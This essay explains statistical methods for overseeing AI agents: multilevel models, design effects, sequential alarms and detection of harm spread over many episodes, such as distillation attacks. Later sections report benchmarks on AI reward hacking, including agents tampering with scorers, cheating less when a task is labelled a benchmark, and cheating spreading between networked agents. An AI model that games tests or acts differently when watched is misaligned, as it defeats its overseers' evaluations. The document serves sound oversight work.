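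The argument is weaker still when it starts from a correlation between groups. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives the example of George Wallace, who ran for US president in 1968 as a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with many Black residents. White voters in those counties were especially likely to vote for him, while only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said in a survey that they had. Someone who saw only the county figures might wrongly conclude that Black voters supported him. Similarly, districts with many new accounts could have many false claims because users with older accounts there have learned a trick.

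Kuriwaki and McCartan also state that such inferences work if, for each type of member, the average outcome is unrelated to how common that type is in the group and to the size of the group, at least after adjusting for other measured differences. The two-customer table violates this condition, because the customer with more long episodes has lower rates for both lengths. An analyst who had only the customers' totals, and extended the line through them to imaginary customers with only short or only long episodes, would estimate rates of 4.7% for short episodes and 1.6% for long ones. The pooled rates are 3.7% and 2.6%.

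Totals alone cannot reveal the violation. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, explain that the errors left over from such a regression are always uncorrelated with the shares, whether or not the condition holds. Totals do limit what the rates can be, though. Customer B had 19 incidents in total, so the rate for its 900 long episodes is at most 2.1%, close to the true 2.0%. Customer A had 44 incidents, and its 100 long episodes could account for anywhere from none to all of them, so their rate could be anywhere from 0% to 44%. Group figures are therefore most informative about the members that make up most of a group.

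### Episodes that share one set of weights

Robinson's subjects were different people, but the episodes of one model all come from the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. One could therefore argue that the ecological fallacy doesn't apply to AI agents, because an agent's failure rate describes the single set of weights that produces every episode.

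The argument is partly right. Let x be a situation, meaning everything the model reads, including its instructions, the user's messages and the results of its tool calls. Let q(x) be the chance that the model then does something the overseer would object to, and let p(x) be the share of a customer's episodes in which x arises. The customer's failure rate is

rate = Σ p(x) q(x)

Some call center clerks are more careful than others, so each has a different probability q of making a given mistake in a given situation. The average over clerks may not describe any of them. One version of a model with fixed settings has the same q with every customer. If the model promises a refund it can't give in 4% of trials of some situation, the next episode with exactly that situation has a 4% chance of such a promise.

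Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall, since it usually can't verify who is writing. The reply to a common message is then a policy for everyone who sends it. Suppose 1,000 users send the delivery agent the same message about a missing $12 dish, and 30 of them are lying. Their records are all the same, so the agent can't tell which 30. Refunding everyone would give $360 to the liars, and refusing everyone would withhold $11,640 from customers who are owed refunds. For a request that could help someone kill many people, the constitution says refusal may be right even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

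A refusal on these grounds uses a premise about the population of senders to decide the reply they will all get. It implies nothing about the particular sender, so it doesn't commit the ecological fallacy. Claude would commit the fallacy if it went on to treat this sender as a probable criminal, and the constitution separately warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

Most comparisons that overseers make are still open to the fallacy, even when the weights are shared. Customers A and B use the same model, yet B's rate is a quarter of A's at every episode length. B may have clearer procedures, better tools or easier complaints, all of which affect which situations arise and so change p(x) but not q(x). "Long episode" isn't a single situation, since it covers thousands of them in different proportions at each customer. An overseer could in principle divide episodes finely enough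 that each category held only one situation, but full transcripts almost never repeat, so most categories would contain one episode. Whether a reply does harm can also depend on facts missing from the model's input, which is why the same refund is correct for 970 users and a mistake for 30.

The shared weights matter more for inferences from one episode to others. If one clerk misreads a rule, other clerks may well read it correctly, but a model that misreads it will probably do so wherever similar wording appears. According to the constitution, copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. A single bad transcript is therefore better evidence about similar episodes than a single human lapse would be about other people. But the shared weights don't make it any safer to infer from correct individual refunds that the total will stay within budget.

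### Is the ecological fallacy invoked too often?

Many epidemiologists think researchers invoke the ecological fallacy too readily. In *The Fallacy of the Ecological Fallacy* (1994), Sharon Schwartz argued that the concept had led researchers to overlook similar errors in studies of individuals and to neglect causes that operate on groups. *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy* (Idrovo, 2011) says public health practitioners commonly assume that any study of groups commits the fallacy. Idrovo's counterexample is radioactive iodine and thyroid cancer in Ukraine, where studies of groups and individuals reached consistent results. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* notes that many papers list the fallacy as a limitation even when they have modeled individuals and areas together, which is the standard way to avoid it.

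*Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) followed up this criticism by reanalyzing the original census data. It included which states had segregation laws for education, which Robinson had left out. The mix of racial and immigrant groups in each state could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between states. Segregation laws were strongly associated with illiteracy, especially among Black people, and the association between race and illiteracy across individuals became considerably weaker once the analysis allowed for differences between states. Robinson's 0.203 therefore partly reflected the states people lived in. Subramanian told Harvard Medical School that Robinson's calculations were "flawless" and that the problem was the conclusion and how later researchers used it. An overseer can make a similar mistake by blaming the model for a failure that the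 customer's procedure caused.

Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, argue that group figures are sometimes better evidence even about individuals. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets may also ride more carefully, so comparing them with other cyclists mixes two effects. A helmet law changes how many people wear helmets without making anyone more careful, so comparing injury rates before and after the law could isolate the effect of helmets. This works only if the law affects injuries through helmet use alone, a condition that seems to have failed in Australia, where the law also discouraged cycling. The delivery company could meet the condition more easily by choosing regions at random and limiting the agent to ten steps there. Comparing incident rates across regions would then show the effect of the limit. Comparing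 long and short episodes would mix that effect with the difficulty of the complaints, because the agent takes longer over harder ones.

Defenders of the warning can reply that the error is still common and that statistical corrections for it are unreliable. Kuppens and Pollet found it in two articles in a leading psychology journal in 2014. Gnaldi and colleagues used individual voting records from a 2012 primary election in Palermo to test three methods for inferring individual behavior from polling-station totals, and all three gave substantially wrong answers. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested old and new methods on elections where the actual results for each group were known, and all of them tended to overstate how differently racial groups voted. Courts in US voting-rights cases regularly hear evidence from such methods. Glenn Firebaugh, a sociologist who commented on the reanalysis of Robinson,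 agreed with the warning against inferring individual relationships from group figures but said readers wrongly took it to mean that only individual data are worth analyzing.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both object to claims about one level that rest only on evidence about another. In *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for health researchers, Lengnick-Hall, Williams and colleagues (2023) ask authors to state the level of everything they measure and to check their wording for both fallacies. By that standard, "customer A has more incidents per episode than customer B" is not a fallacy, because it is a claim about customers based on data about customers. Overseers of agents also have an advantage over Robinson's colleagues, who had no individual records. A company that keeps its transcripts can calculate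 the within-group and between-group slopes separately, or fit a model that estimates both levels at once.

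## Dividing risk between model, task, user and customer

A multilevel model is a regression that estimates variation at several levels at once. Fitted to an agent's episodes, it can estimate how much incident rates differ between customers, between users of the same customer, and between task types or versions of the agent's underlying model. Education researchers use multilevel models to separate the effect of a school from the effects of its classes and pupils. An agent's episodes are similarly nested, because each episode belongs to one user and each user to one customer. Task type and model version are instead crossed with customers, which means that the same type of task, such as a complaint about a missing dish, comes up at many customers, and one model version serves many customers.

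### The equation

Suppose an overseer records whether each episode had an incident, such as a refund to an impostor. Let p be the probability of an incident. The statistical model adds effects to the log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, because adding them directly to p could push it below 0 or above 1. A probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds doubles the odds, which nearly doubles the probability when incidents are rare.

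For episode i, from user u of customer c, with task type k and model version v, the model is

logit(pᵢ) = β₀ + β_W(xᵢ − x̄_c) + β_B x̄_c + γz_c + a_c + b_u + t_k + m_v + d_cv

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The baseline log-odds, when every other term is zero |
| xᵢ | 1 if the episode is long, 0 if it is short |
| x̄_c | The share of the customer's episodes that are long |
| β_W | The within-group slope: how risk differs between long and short episodes of the same customer |
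| β_B | The between-group slope: how risk differs between customers with more and fewer long episodes |
| γz_c | The effect of a known feature of the customer, with z_c = 1 if its procedure omits the identity check |
| a_c | Whatever else makes this customer's episodes riskier or safer |
| b_u | Whatever makes this user's episodes riskier or safer than others at the same customer |
| t_k | The effect of the task type |
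| m_v | The effect of the model version, compared with the first version |
| d_cv | Any extra risk when this customer and this version are combined |

If the baseline is −4.6, a customer effect of 0.7 and a user effect of 1.1 bring the log-odds to −2.8, a probability of 5.7%. The statistical model treats the user effects b_u as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates its standard deviation, rather than estimating each user's effect in isolation. It does the same for customers, task types and combinations. There are usually too few model versions for this, so each version gets its own coefficient.

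Including the group average x̄_c lets the model estimate the within-group and between-group slopes separately. Lengnick-Hall and colleagues advise researchers to check how they have centered such variables, because centering changes what the coefficients mean. If an analyst enters xᵢ without subtracting the average, the coefficient on x̄_c becomes β_B − β_W. In the earlier two-customer table, β_W is about 0.7 and β_B about −1.1, so the software would print −1.8 instead of −1.1.

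Both x̄_c and z_c describe customers, but x̄_c is an average over a customer's episodes, while z_c is a feature of the customer itself. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* calls the first kind of measure derived and the second integral. A neighborhood's median income is derived, while the presence of a dialysis clinic is integral. A missing identity check is also integral, since it doesn't vary between a customer's episodes. The customer can fix it, whereas a high share of long episodes, which is a derived measure, may only reflect harder complaints.

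### How much 10,000 clean episodes show

Suppose 100 users have had 100 episodes each and reviewers have found no incidents. If all 10,000 episodes were independent, they would be strong evidence of a low incident rate. But one user's episodes tend to resemble each other, because the same person asks similar things in similar ways, so a user's hundredth episode adds less evidence than a new user's first.

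The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of total variation that lies between groups and not within them:

ρ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

ρ also measures how much one incident raises the chance of another. If one of a user's episodes has had an incident, the chance that another of that user's episodes has one is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.05, the chance rises from 1% to about 6%.

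The design effect turns ρ into a correction for sample size. Suppose each of a user's m episodes has variance σ², and each pair of them has covariance ρσ². The variance of their sum is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is the variance of m independent episodes multiplied by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 10,000 episodes therefore carry about as much information as 10,000 / 5.95 ≈ 1,680 independent ones. More episodes from the same users would help little, because the effective number approaches a limit of 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 as m grows.

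The rule of three gives an upper bound on the incident rate when no incidents have been observed. If n independent episodes each have an incident with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n episodes without an incident, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 episodes the bound is 300 incidents per million, and for 1,680 it is nearly 1,800 per million.

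Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this adjustment a first-order heuristic because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing zero incidents. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each user has their own incident rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. With the same 100 users and ρ = 0.05, that model gives a bound of about 0.085%, or 850 per million. A different pattern with nearly the same ρ gives a higher bound. If 3% of users have incidents in 5% of their episodes and everyone else has none, the overall rate is 0.15%, and a sample of 100 users would still show no incidents about one time in twenty. The overseer can't tell from a clean record which pattern holds, and can't estimate ρ from it either, because data with no incidents have no variation. The value of ρ has to come from earlier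 deployments or near misses.

The number of users limits how low an incident rate the data can establish, whatever the value of ρ. By the rule of three, applied to users instead of episodes, a random sample of 100 users could have missed a kind of user who makes up 3% of the population. If those users cause an incident in every episode, the true rate is 3%.

An analyst also has to know which scale the software uses for ρ. Software for logistic models often reports it on the log-odds scale, where the within-group variance is by convention π²/3, or about 3.29. If users' log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.42, ρ on that scale is 0.05. When ρ is calculated for the incidents themselves, at a rate of 1%, it is only about 0.002, which gives a design effect of 1.2 for 100 episodes per user. Using 0.05 in the formula would overstate the design effect about fivefold.

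### Estimating the rate of a small customer

Suppose one customer has had 2 incidents in 20 episodes and another has had 200 in 2,000. Both have a raw rate of 10%, but the evidence about the first is much weaker. If every customer's true rate were 1%, about 17 in every 1,000 customers with 20 episodes would still have two or more incidents by chance, giving them a raw rate at least ten times their true one.

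Partial pooling estimates a group's rate by combining its own data with the average over all groups. Suppose customers' rates vary around 1% according to a Beta(2, 198) distribution, which an analyst could estimate from their past records. This prior counts as much as 200 episodes with 2 incidents. For a customer with k incidents in n episodes, the estimate is

(2 + k) / (200 + n)

The small customer's estimate is 4 / 220, or 1.8%, and its own data have a weight of 20 / 220, or 9%. The large customer's estimate is 202 / 2,200, or 9.2%, and its own data have a weight of 91%. The overseer would treat the two alike with no pooling, and would give both the overall average with complete pooling.

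The estimate for the small customer is a compromise with a wide range, from about 0.5% to 4%. It can also be dangerously low, because Beta(2, 198) assumes that most customers are similar, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the small customer has just installed a broken payment tool, it doesn't belong to that population, and averaging it with the others hides the fault. The large customer's 9.2% suggests that the assumption fails for some customers, since a rate that high would almost never occur under the prior. Partial pooling is a good way to rank hundreds of customers for attention, but it doesn't justify leaving two transcripts unread when both record serious incidents.

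### Blaming the model or the customer

A fault at one customer can look like a fault in the model when customers use model versions in different proportions. For example, if customer C has a faulty identity tool and moves most of its traffic to version 2 early, the tool's failures can make version 2 look worse than version 1.

| | Other customers | Customer C | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) |
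| Version 2 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 910 of 10,000 (9.1%) |

The two versions have the same rate at every customer, so the multilevel model would assign the difference in totals to the customer term a_c and estimate the version term m_v as roughly zero. Someone who compares only the totals will conclude that version 2 is almost five times as risky and may withdraw it.

The opposite mistake occurs when a flaw in the model affects only some tasks. Suppose version 2 mishandles 10% of complaints about allergens and 1% of all others, for every customer. At customer D, which sells to people with allergies, 60% of complaints concern allergens, compared with 2% elsewhere. D's incident rate is then 6.4% and everyone else's is about 1.2%. D's procedures look faulty until the overseer compares allergen complaints at D with those at other customers and finds the same 10% rate. The term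 t_k captures this effect if the task labels are fine enough to separate allergen complaints from others.

Both repairs need overlap between customers, versions and tasks. If D were the only customer on version 2 and the only one with allergen complaints, no regression could separate the effects of customer, version and task. The company would have to create the missing combinations by running D's past complaints through version 1 in a test environment, or by giving version 2 another customer's procedures. Randomly assigning some traffic to each version would create the overlap from the start.

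Sometimes a failure results from the combination of customer and model version. A customer's procedure might say "refund the item or replace it if unavailable", which version 1 follows as intended but version 2 treats as permission to do both. The term d_cv measures this effect, but it can't determine who should have prevented the failure. The developer could have tested for such readings, and the customer could have written a clearer rule.

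Variance shares also don't measure harm that is the same everywhere. If a model cheats in 10% of episodes for every user, customer and task, the between-group variances are all zero and the cheating is reflected only in β₀. So if the customer level explains 60% of the variation, an overseer can't conclude that customers cause 60% of the harm.

### Harold Shipman and Lucia de Berk

Rates mattered to judgments about one person in two well-known examples from medicine. In one, checks on single cases missed a murderer whom the rates could have exposed, and in the other, a calculation about rates helped convict an innocent nurse.

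Harold Shipman was a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester. A jury convicted him in January 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry later identified 215 victims over more than two decades. He usually killed with injections of diamorphine. Most victims were elderly, and Shipman certified the deaths himself, often as heart disease, stroke or old age. If the family chose cremation, a second doctor had to sign, but that doctor relied largely on Shipman's account. Each death was plausible given the information the certifying system collected.

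A doctor at a neighboring practice, Linda Reynolds, noticed the large number of these forms and reported her concern to the coroner in March 1998. The police found no evidence of crime, and Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest that September.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when routine monitoring could have raised an alarm. Their method compares two hypotheses after each new observation, for instance that a doctor's death rate is as expected or that it is higher. If the alternative is a doubled rate, a simple version of the score is

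score = O × ln 2 − E

where O is the number of deaths so far and E the number expected for patients of that age and sex. An alarm at a score of 4.6 keeps the chance of ever accusing a doctor with a normal rate to about 1%. The same test would work for an agent. A customer with an expected 3 incidents a week and an actual 6 gains about 1.16 points a week and sets off the alarm in the fourth week, while a customer with 3 loses points.

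The test would have raised an alarm about Shipman's older patients in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. The choice of expected rate therefore shifted the alarm by twelve years. It also affects how many innocent doctors come under suspicion. Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues (2004), in *An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality*, looked into doctors whom the inquiry's statistical work had flagged and found that deaths in nursing homes were a plausible explanation. A company that monitors 10,000 customers with a 1% false-alarm rate should expect up to 100 false alarms to investigate. Shipman was convicted on evidence about particular deaths, including morphine in exhumed bodies and medical records that he had altered afterward.

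Lucia de Berk was a nurse in The Hague. A Dutch court sentenced her to life in prison in 2003, and an appeal court upheld the sentence in 2004, finding her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders. Another court acquitted her in 2010, after experts concluded the deaths could have been natural.

Part of the case against her was a claim that the probability of her being present at so many incidents by chance alone was 1 in 342 million. On her main ward, staff had recorded 8 incidents in 1,029 shifts, all during the 142 shifts she worked. If incidents fall on shifts at random, the probability of this is about 1 in 9 million. The statistician multiplied this by 27, because any of the ward's 27 nurses might have come under suspicion, and then by the corresponding probabilities for two other wards, 0.014 and 0.072.

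Multiplying probabilities in this way makes any busy nurse look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary probability of 0.5 on each of 20 wards would end up with about one in a million. The calculation also assumed that, without a crime, every nurse has the same chance of an incident on every shift. Nurses differ for innocent reasons, such as which patients and hours they take and how readily they call a doctor, and the calculation had no equivalent of b_u to account for this. In *Elementary Statistics on Trial*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2018) allowed for such differences and used corrected counts, and the chance of a record like hers rose to a few percent.

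The counts needed correcting because hospital staff looked for suspicious events after they began to suspect de Berk, and her presence influenced what they classified as an incident. Her defenders pointed out that the main ward had seven deaths in the three years before she worked there and six in the three years she did. Even if the figure of 1 in 342 million had been correct, it would have been the probability of the data if she was innocent, not the probability that she was innocent. A court has to weigh that figure against how rarely nurses murder patients and how likely the same data would be if she were guilty.

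The death counts for Shipman came from certificates and registers compiled for other purposes, whereas the people who gathered the incidents in de Berk's case already suspected her. An overseer who suspects one customer or version should therefore define what counts as an incident before searching, and have reviewers label transcripts without seeing where they came from, as Keeta's reviewers do.

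### Nested data in AI tests

Evaluators of AI models have the same problem with repeated questions and repeated runs. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) popularized a correction from economics, clustered standard errors. The usual standard error assumes that scores are independent. The clustered version adds up how far pairs of scores in the same cluster depart from the mean together, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates it:

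SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that clustered standard errors on some popular tests were more than three times the usual ones. Unlike this formula, a multilevel model requires an assumption about how the correlation arises, but it also gives estimates at each level. If the two methods give different standard errors, the multilevel model's assumption about the correlation may be wrong.

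For agents, the clusters are often tasks that an evaluator has run many times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the variance of an average success rate over M tasks with N runs each into two parts:

variance = τ² / M + q / (MN)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and q is the average variance between runs of one task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second part. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the average success rate was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of only 0.025. The true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third and the design effect 7.3. This predicts a similar gap between the standard errors, a factor of √7.3, or 2.7.

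The first part belongs in the calculation only if the 20 tasks are meant to represent other tasks. In that case, repeating them does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. If an evaluator only wants to know how an agent does on those 20, enough runs will give an answer as precise as they like.

Published results often leave unclear what is being counted. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't say how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not a rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur also warns against counting each message as a separate trial when a human tester sends a hundred in a row and adapts each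 to the last reply. The whole sequence is one trial, and a second requires starting again with a different tester or with no memory of the first attempt.

Applying the design effect can also lower the estimated precision of a comparison when it should be raised. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had 2,400 answers to 120 prompts and an intraclass correlation of 0.258. The design effect of 5.9 leaves an effective sample of 407 for comparisons between prompts. But every model answered every prompt, so a comparison between models can subtract out prompt difficulty, which makes it more precise than it would be with independent samples. An overseer who compares two versions on the same complaints gains precision in the same way and should analyze the differences complaint by complaint.

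Hierarchical Bayesian models go beyond the standard error by estimating how much each level contributes to the variation in results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses them in a framework described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Partial pooling makes the framework usable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which is common when a single agent run is expensive. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to agent leaderboards. The standard deviation was 0.78 between models and 0.88 for particular models on particular tasks, so a model's overall rank is a weaker guide to its performance on a given task than one might expect. For the pairing of a model with a scaffold, the software that runs its tools, the standard deviation was 0.36, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from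 0.05 to 0.61.

An average over tasks can hide gains and losses on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training on business tasks. Its success rate in banking support rose by 14.5 percentage points, the largest gain of five areas. Of the 104 banking tasks, the observed success rate rose on 69 and fell on 28. Some of those declines are noise from the limited number of runs, but a bank that depends on one of the 28 tasks has reason to test it before upgrading.

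### What 25 scenarios can support

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan published the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports scores of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

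Faisal's article also states that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios". That is impossible with 25 scenarios, since the smallest share above zero is 4%. An average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others, or that it cheated occasionally in several. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never elsewhere scores 4%, almost the same as one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first agent has a specific fault that a developer might find and fix.

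The test can support the claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than Opus 5.5 in scenarios like these, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, well below 62.8%. The figures give much weaker support for ranking the models with low rates. Google's 8.0% lies just outside the interval for Opus 5.5, but it is also uncertain, and the models should be compared scenario by scenario because they all faced the same ones. More repeats would narrow the uncertainty within each scenario, but there would still be only 25 scenarios. If an agent had never cheated in any of them, and they were a random sample of situations, the 95% bound would still allow it to cheat regularly in up to 11% of such situations.

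Gray Swan's scenarios aren't a random sample of what users ask for. They were designed to make cheating possible, so a score of 4.1% doesn't mean that 4.1% of a customer's episodes will involve cheating. A different set of scenarios can also change how models compare. Gray Swan's figures put Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 level, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative report on a different benchmark, gives average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating happened in two of the environments. In one environment, adding a line that said it was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Tests that a model recognizes as tests may therefore underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use, and running more of them would make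 the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

### Where the estimates break down

Multilevel models need enough groups at every level. A company with a million episodes from four customers has only four observations of how customers differ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. An overseer who has data on only one model version can't estimate m_v, so a clean record under that version gives no statistical bound for the next version.

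When clusters are large, even a small error in ρ can change the design effect substantially. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. Across pairs of closely ranked models, the median intraclass correlation was only 0.001, yet the median design effect was 1.88, and for one pair it reached 31.5. These estimates of ρ are uncertain because they rest on only 14 subjects.

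The division of variance also depends on choices that the data may not settle. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) separated the contribution of the underlying model from that of the agent's design. It compared eight ways of grouping the tasks and the interactions, and reported results from the one that predicted best. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that an analyst who pools several tasks without first subtracting each task's average counts differences in difficulty as differences between agents, which can raise the intraclass correlation above its value on any single task. If the share of risk attributed to customers changes from 20% to 60% under another reasonable grouping, an overseer should report both figures.

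Missing labels cause a different problem. If privacy rules keep user identities out of the logs, the overseer can't tell 10,000 episodes from 10,000 people apart from 10,000 episodes from 100. Accounts are an imperfect substitute, because one person may open several and a family may share one. Logs may also omit when harm occurred. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a company that wants to know whether a stricter safety check, which stops an episode when a risk score gets too high, would have prevented past harm. If the log records only whether harm occurred, the company can't tell whether it came before or after the point where the check would have stopped the agent. Collecting more episodes with the same gap doesn't resolve this. In their experiments, leaving out the timing raised the highest harm rate consistent with the log by as much as 2.5 times.

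The equation also assumes that episodes are independent once customer, user, task and version are accounted for. Agents that share messages or files violate this assumption. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that, in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the company's refund agents could read each other's notes, 10,000 clean episodes might be worth far fewer than 1,680 independent ones, and grouping them by user or customer would not reveal this.

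## Harms whose evidence is spread over many episodes

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post from Anthropic, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out that a user who asks an agent to click a button on a web page may be testing the page's interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks on their ads. The transcript of one click can look the same in both cases. After reading 200 of the user's transcripts, a reviewer might see that the user always works on one company's pages, or that the clicks land on ads across dozens of unrelated sites.

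### Witness sets

Some witness sets prove a violation, such as the 2,501 refunds that exceed the monthly budget. Others, such as a set of clicks, only make fraud probable, so an overseer also has to decide how probable is enough. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (2026), Stein, Brown and colleagues search collections of transcripts for witness sets without knowing their size in advance. They score each episode by how likely it is to belong to at least one such set, so an episode that looks harmless alone can score high.

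Reviewers who use a per-episode monitor can judge a whole collection by its highest score. This works if a single transcript reveals the harm. But suppose 6 of 600 episodes belong to a misuse campaign and look no different from the rest. The highest-scoring episode then has only a 1% chance of being one of the six. A reviewer who opens it will almost certainly find an odd but innocent request, and about 99% of the episodes further down the list will be innocent too.

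Adding up the scores of a user's episodes can help when each one is slightly suspicious, as with the clicks, but not when an episode is suspicious only beside another, as with two refunds for the same dish. People who divide a harmful task into innocuous-looking requests exploit the same weakness, and no per-episode rule can identify such cases exactly.

### Copying a model through ordinary exchanges

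Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach.

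One prompt that Anthropic gives as typical instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any company might write such a prompt, but it became evidence of copying because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other clues appeared only in the aggregate. Accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic in sync, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

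Later figures are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. The exchanges attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. In a September advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models across millions of interactions, according to the news site MeriTalk. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander".

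Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its counts depend on which accounts it linked to each company. It linked them partly through network addresses and data about the requests, which someone reading only the conversations would not see.

Each of these exchanges broke Anthropic's terms on its own, because it came from a fraudulent account, but the text of most exchanges was weak evidence of the fraud. Training a rival model on Claude's answers is a further harm, and it takes a great many exchanges. Some requests were suspicious even alone, such as those that tried to make Claude write out its internal reasoning, and Anthropic has built detectors for them. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data the copiers obtained by around 90% to 99%.

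In another case, even the full set of transcripts might not have revealed the deception. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users, while the studio advertised its service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". A reviewer who read many exchanges together would have found thousands of personas under one operator, but a legitimate companion app could have those too, and the transcripts did not include the false advertising.

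### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose 1 in 10,000 users runs a click farm. Every click-farm episode includes a click on a page with ads, and so do two-thirds of honest users' episodes. Such a click is 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 times as likely in a click farm's episode as in an honest user's, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. One episode with such a click is very weak evidence, because it raises the probability that the user runs a click farm only from 0.010% to 0.015%.

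If the episodes are independent, their ratios multiply. After n such episodes in a row,

odds of fraud = (1 / 9,999) × 1.5ⁿ

The odds are the probability of fraud divided by the probability of honesty, and they start at 1 to 9,999.

| Episodes in a row | 1.5ⁿ | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 25% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 95% |

Counting users gives the same answer. Among a million users, 100 are click farms. About 300 honest users would have 20 such episodes in a row by chance, so click farms make up 100 of the about 400 users with that record. Only about five honest users would have 30 in a row, so click farms make up 100 of the about 105 users with that longer record.

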